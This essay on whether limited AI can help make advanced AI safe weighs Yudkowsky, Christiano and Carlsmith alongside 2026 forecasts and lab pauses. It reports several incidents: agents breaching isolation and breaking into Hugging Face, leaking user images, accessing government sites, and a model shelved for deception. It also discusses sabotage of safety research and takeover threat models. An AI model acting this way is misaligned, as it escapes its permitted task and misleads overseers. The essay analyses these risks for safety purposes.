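AI tools help only the institutions that use them. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites US Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. According to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. The benefits are slower to appear. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect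 on operating profit, the same share as before.

These figures cover the economy in general, but a few hundred people using AI in the right offices of a regulator could make a difference. They would probably face the same obstacles, though, including old computer systems, rules about confidential data and managers who must sign off on every change.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They therefore call for institutional reform, and they describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. A resilient society can withstand a shock and recover, for instance because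 its hospitals can keep working when their computers fail. Resilience helps even if nobody predicted which shock would come.

Yudkowsky made a similar observation in 2021 and drew a much darker conclusion. He thought regulation was already holding back vaccines and house building more than technology was, but that a hostile AI would not wait for permission. If both points are right, slow institutions delay the defenders' use of AI much more than the attacker's.

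The delay is harmful when AI moves this fast. Suppose an international agreement takes four years, and AI removes a whole year of drafting and analysis. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would double ten times in the remaining three years, and the negotiators would be writing rules for systems that can do tasks about a thousand times as long as when they started. Reform that lets officials decide faster could therefore help more than a better forecasting model. Officials could also agree in advance on what they will do if an AI passes a certain test, so that they do some of the slow work before an emergency.

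AI can also slow institutions down. If it lets a regulator read five times as many pages but companies submit ten times as many, the regulator falls further behind. Yudkowsky could imagine the economy losing 5% of its output because language models had learned to file lawsuits and environmental objections automatically.

### Persuasion and the concentration of power

An AI that helps a group find common ground has to predict what each member will accept, and those predictions are also useful for manipulating the members. If an AI mediator drafts sixteen statements that the group would find about equally acceptable, whoever controls the mediator can choose the one that best serves their own interests, and the group will still be satisfied.

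Conversational AI can already shift political opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Wentworth suggested AI propaganda as an example of a pivotal act that might not anger governments, though not as a serious plan. Modest AI can therefore do harm, since such a campaign could consist entirely of messages that a skilled human could have written.

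Forecasting and monitoring tools carry a related risk. A government that can cheaply inspect every data centre can probably also inspect its political opponents' computers. A company with much better forecasts than its regulator can plan around new rules before the regulator finishes writing them. Critch's distributed process depends on many parties being able to act and to check one another, so who gets these tools matters as well as how good the tools are. Courts, legislatures, journalists and smaller states need them too, but are often the slowest to buy new software.

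AI also weakens one of the obstacles Critch describes. A laboratory that plans to seize control, or a government that wants to ignore its own laws, needs staff to help, and some of them may refuse or warn others. If AI workers can do those jobs and follow any order, a few people at the top no longer need everyone else's cooperation. One protection is to train AI systems to refuse such orders, and another is to keep people in the positions where a refusal would stop the plan.

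## Whether modest AI can protect against AI that is not modest

A company that limits its AI to ordinary, carefully checked work is still at risk from companies that don't. Careful developers also need a way to stop careless ones, to survive what those developers build, or to make it easy for them to be careful too.

### The case against weak pivotal acts

Yudkowsky set out this objection to modest AI in his June 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. The chips that run AI are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He therefore expected that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five others could too, and that weaker groups would follow. If every large company refused to build dangerous AI, that would only delay the problem, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide.

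Yudkowsky wrote that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The rivals are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them, and they will resist. If ordinary human ability were enough to stop them, somebody could do it today. So the careful side needs an AI that can do things its own staff could not work out, and such an AI could also do great harm. Yudkowsky thought developers could not separate the useful ability from the dangerous one, just as they could not build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

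He concluded that there are no "pivotal weak acts", tasks that a harmlessly weak AI could do and that would stop every other AI from destroying the world. He said he would accept a more powerful AI that carried out the necessary feat with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

His point about other developers is strong. Suppose six developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 47%. If one developer eliminates its own risk, that chance falls only to 41%. If all six adopt a method that cuts their individual risk to 2%, it falls to 11%. With 30 developers at 2% each, however, it is back up to 45%. A safety method that everyone uses can therefore do much more than one company's restraint, but only while there are few developers.

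Protection against more powerful AI may not have to come from a single very powerful AI. Governments already have the power to close a data centre, and the main thing they lack is agreement that they should. Some defences also work against an attacker smarter than the defender. For example, no attacker can exploit a flaw that a Lean proof has ruled out, though bribing an employee might still work.

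Yudkowsky's main evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and not found one. This counts against any single modest task being enough, but it counts much less against thousands of them together. He would probably answer that combining partial measures is no use if the next dangerous project still goes ahead.

### Whether useful help is already dangerous

In November 2021 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah summarized the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky for a newsletter. Ngo, he wrote, hoped that a narrow AI could outperform people at alignment research without making long-term plans in the real world. Shah wrote that Yudkowsky found this plausible but unlikely, but when the two discussed the draft, Yudkowsky said it was not even plausible. He thought such an AI would be dangerous because the work itself is so powerful, whatever method the AI uses. He compared asking for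 a safely weak system that can save the world to asking for "nonwet water".

Shah suggested a milder wording, that any AI that helps alignment research enough to make a difference is almost certainly already dangerous. This wording allows for safe AI that helps a little.

The experiments of 2026 count against the stronger version. Claude Opus 4.8 found training methods that beat human proposals for all seven faults where Anthropic's researchers compared the two, and it didn't need the ability to take over the world to find them. But nobody has shown that such methods would make a superintelligence safe, so the milder version could still be true.

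Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagreed about an AI that only describes plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky saw little benefit in this, because a plan powerful enough to save the world could also do terrible damage when people followed it, and an AI that offered only weaker plans would be useless. Shah thought this restriction would help more, because a plan could cause extinction only if it was too complicated for the people following it to foresee the results. Precautions like this raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes deadly, though they don't solve the problem. Shah thought they might raise it far enough for people to get the help they need before AI reaches it.

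Yudkowsky also complained that optimists describe helpful AI too vaguely. He said they imagine it handing over complete recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. This suggests a useful test for modest AI, which is whether a proposal names one task that is both useful enough and safe enough. Verifying important software arguably passes, because people can check the proofs that make the work valuable. "Helping with alignment" is too vague to pass unless the proposal specifies which part of alignment the AI will do.

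### Why help might come before danger

Christiano's main reply is that before any AI can build advanced nanotechnology, other systems will have done something slightly less impressive. He points out in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training weeds out systems that hide their abilities. By the time an AI can build nanotechnology, he thinks, the earlier systems will either have greatly advanced human research or have killed people in "more boring ways". He also expects AI to get better at improving itself gradually, by doing research and development much as people do, with no threshold after which it suddenly improves much faster.

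He grants that this doesn't eliminate the problem, since AI might fail at alignment for the same reasons people do. But he claims that AI speeds up alignment research as well as capabilities research, so rapid self-improvement need not outpace alignment research. This depends on AI being about as good at both, and it may get better at capabilities research first, because developers can measure capability more easily than alignment.

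The "free energy" in his argument includes easy money and badly defended computers that a hostile AI could exploit to grow. Suppose such an AI starts with 1/100,000 of everyone else's combined resources and doubles its own every month. If nobody else grows, it catches up in about 17 months. If other people and their AI systems double their resources every two months, it needs about 33 months, and if they grow as fast as it does, it never catches up.

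This protection comes from ordinary economic activity, so nobody has to plan it. But it works only if the other AI systems stay on humanity's side. A hostile AI could also steal resources instead of competing for them. Carlsmith lists this protection among the ways AI could help with safety but doubts that it is the most effective focus for safety efforts.

### Two feedback loops

The order of arrival matters so much because both of Carlsmith's feedback loops, for capability and for safety, depend on AI labour. In the safety loop, each AI that people can use safely helps them handle a more capable one. People stay safe as long as they can handle the most capable AI in use.

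Suppose that without help from AI, alignment would take six more years and dangerous AI would arrive in four. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment takes three years and dangerous AI arrives in two. The gap shrinks from two years to one, but alignment still comes too late. To close the gap, AI has to speed up alignment at least one and a half times as much as it speeds up capabilities, or developers have to hold back capabilities for a year while alignment work continues.

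Carlsmith's strategy allows for both AI-assisted safety research and restraint in AI development, but restraint also slows the safety research. While developers hold back stronger models, safety researchers can use only the AI they already have.

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, John Wentworth objected that it doesn't say whose AI has to stay within the safe range. Survival depends on every developer, and developers differ in how capable their best system is and how well they can handle it. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed this in an earlier essay and left it out of this one to keep the model simple. The simplification matters because it leaves out the problem Yudkowsky started from, which is that a strong safety loop inside one company doesn't protect anyone from a company that has none.

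### How people could miss the sweet spot

The sweet spot ends where AI becomes able to disempower humanity, and that point depends partly on people's precautions. A model that could escape from a badly secured data centre may be unable to escape from a well-secured one, so better security lets people safely use more capable AI. Modest AI can help build those defences and so widen the sweet spot.

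A pause also achieves more inside the sweet spot than before it. If AI makes safety research four times as fast, a one-year pause gives researchers four years' worth of work at the old human pace, rather than the one year they would have gained by pausing before AI could help. But Carlsmith doesn't think this settles when to pause, because earlier restraint may make later restraint easier by giving companies and governments practice. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race towards disaster and brake at the last second.

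There may be no sweet spot, because AI may become able to disempower humanity before it is much help. Or progress may be so fast that the sweet spot ends before people can use it. Suppose it runs from AI that can do one-week tasks to AI that can do eight-week tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as they have recently, the sweet spot lasts about eleven months. If AI also doubles the pace of its own development, the sweet spot lasts less than six months.

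People might also have enough time but fail to get useful work out of the AI. An AI capable of excellent safety research would then produce worse research, and nobody would know how to get it to do better.

Carlsmith calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone". AI in this zone could disempower humanity, and people would have to rely on it choosing not to. The danger is greater if a single AI system could take over easily in several ways than if takeover would need thousands of systems to cooperate on a difficult plan.

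### Bad evaluation, sabotage and dangerous options

All three of Carlsmith's core objections apply to modest AI. One is that people may not be able to evaluate safety work well enough to get good work. Bowkis and colleagues showed how this could lead to a wrong safety assessment even if no AI intends harm.

An AI that seeks power may also deliberately do safety work badly while doing other work well. If AI makes both safety and capabilities research ten times faster, but half the safety results are subtly false, safety moves at best half as fast as capabilities. It may move much more slowly than that, because researchers will build on the false results. An AI that recognizes a test could also do well on it and sabotage later work. Keeping the work modest helps, since people are more likely to spot sabotage in experiments they could have run themselves.

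The remaining objection, which is close to Shah's wording of Yudkowsky's view, is that any AI with enough ability and access to help seriously would also have dangerous options. The danger depends heavily on the AI's access as well as its ability. An agent that trains small models on one chip has far fewer ways to do harm than the same agent with control of a company's largest computers. But safety researchers will eventually want to study the largest models, and agents that help with those will need more access.

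Some people conclude from these objections that humans must make radical progress on alignment before they can safely get much help from AI. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 argument by Leahy and co-authors that plans to align AI step by step with AI's help have their steps in the wrong order. Such plans use AI to solve alignment, but people need alignment before they can rely on that AI.

Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI labour now, before anyone has seriously tried to automate alignment research. The argument about order seems right for AI that could take over if it wanted to, but too strong for AI whose work people can check and whose access they can limit. Modest AI may be useful even if MIRI is right that only people with enhanced intelligence can solve alignment, since it could speed up the brain research needed to enhance them.

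### How much time may be left

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks there may be very little time. In November 2026, all of its forecasters who took part predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Lifland and colleagues report that the forecasters put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

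METR's assessment of Anthropic was the group's biggest reason. They calculate from METR's estimates that AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

There are reasons to be cautious about this forecast. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the forecast, notes that METR's figure for the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions are. The group's view also changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts were only slightly shorter than before and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked the scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025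 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

Agents did very badly on open-ended research in 2026, which also suggests that replacing human researchers could take longer. But some people who used to disagree with Yudkowsky about how fast AI would advance are now worried too. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), Christiano has warned on a podcast that AI researchers far better than humans might arrive within a year.

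The group's methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. On the pessimistic assumption that the sweet spot ends when such a researcher arrives, that would leave between three and about nineteen months from November 2026. Anthropic's agents needed at most 48 hours to search for a better training method, so dozens or even hundreds of such searches would fit. Part of the internet's migration to new cryptography might also fit. Most of the repairs to open-source software would come too late at the present rate, as would most international agreements. Modest AI could therefore still help if timelines are short, but mainly with work that doesn't have to wait for volunteers, factories or governments.

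### What happened in 2026

The incidents of 2026 suggest that AI can do real harm well before it can take over the world. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated and found that hundreds of agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

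A small risk per agent can become a large risk across many agents. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking out of its permitted task, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. If others then copy it, as they did in Vaid's experiments, many more agents can break out than would have done so independently. Whether AI is still in the sweet spot therefore depends on what a large group of agents could do together, including agents that a company has assigned to safety work.

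Isolation failed in other incidents too. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes an OpenAI agent that found a gap in its internet restrictions while training on search tasks. The agent used a public chatbot service, and users' images leaked as a result. Other agents accessed government websites without permission.

These events partly support both sides. As Christiano expected, AI showed dangerous behaviour while people could still study it and respond. But the agents got past precautions that their developer had relied on, and the sweet spot exists only if such precautions work.

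One response came in September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. So testing before release can stop a product even when competition is fierce. The tests worked in this case because they revealed the faults, but a model that hid its faults well might have passed. Cancelling a release also doesn't by itself stop a company from using a model internally, where it could still help build the next one.

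### Whether a careful developer can keep up

Restraint puts an AI company at a disadvantage against its competitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Yet in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz says matched Anthropic's best model on Epoch AI's capability index. One pause and one cancelled release clearly didn't stop OpenAI from competing.

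Anthropic has also accepted some delay. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. METR found that Anthropic's models had recently been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined index of test results. At that rate, they would gain about three points in six weeks and about one in 14 days.

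How well a careful developer can keep up depends on what it gives up. If it has a six-month lead but uses no AI in its capabilities research, a rival that uses AI to progress 1.7 times as fast would catch up in less than nine months.

But modest use doesn't require giving up AI. Suppose careful checking removes only a fifth of the benefit the first developer gets from AI, so that it progresses 1.56 times as fast as before. Its lead would then last about three and a half years. In practice the lead would probably be shorter, because AI's effect on progress is growing and a rival that pulls ahead can speed up further. If people have to check everything by hand, most of the benefit could disappear, and the careful developer would fall behind almost as quickly as one that uses no AI.

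Automatic monitors and proof checkers therefore help developers stay competitive as well as safe. They make restraint less burdensome, so rivals might adopt it too.

### Limits that apply to everyone

A developer loses less by holding back if its rivals do the same. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

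This goes further than most arguments for modest AI, which restrict how people use a system rather than how capable it is. A cap on capability would keep developers in the sweet spot for longer. It could also keep them from using stronger AI that might help with safety, so where to set the first limit depends on how much the AI allowed under it can help. OpenAI doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

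The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. If perplexity falls to four, identifying each word or fragment takes one bit less information on average. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit than computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from companies using their computers more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would miss.

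Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which offers to collaborate on shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but also explains the drawbacks of using perplexity. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures only the first stage, so it misses much of what makes models capable. A company could stay under the perplexity limit and put more effort into the second stage.

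Much of the extra reinforcement learning would reward models for getting results, which is how models have learned to cheat on tests. A badly chosen limit could therefore leave companies with models that are just as capable but harder to trust. A better limit would probably combine several measures and include tests of what finished models can do.

It would also have to cover what companies do before release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations about the same access as its own risk staff. These measures are more useful for detecting AI that builds better AI than for comparing finished products.

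Trust matters even if every company would prefer to slow down. Suppose a company gains 5 units if it and its two rivals all hold back, but loses 10 if it holds back and at least one rival doesn't. If it thinks each rival has an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that both do is 64%, and it should expect to lose 0.4 units by holding back. At 90%, the chance that both do is 81%, and it should expect to gain about 2.2. Moderately better monitoring could therefore sustain an agreement that would otherwise fail, and modest AI could help with that monitoring.

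A law would do more than a voluntary agreement because it can bind companies that don't want to join. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation to slow frontier AI, while 凤凰网 notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't mention a role for government. But a national law wouldn't bind foreign developers. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself. China might then use such a model even if the company that developed it had held it back.

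Yudkowsky's time limit also applies to any agreement among the leading companies to pause. If other developers are a year behind and the leaders stop for two years, the others catch up after one. The leaders could stop for less than a year and use that time to strengthen defences, but a longer pause would have to bind the other developers too.
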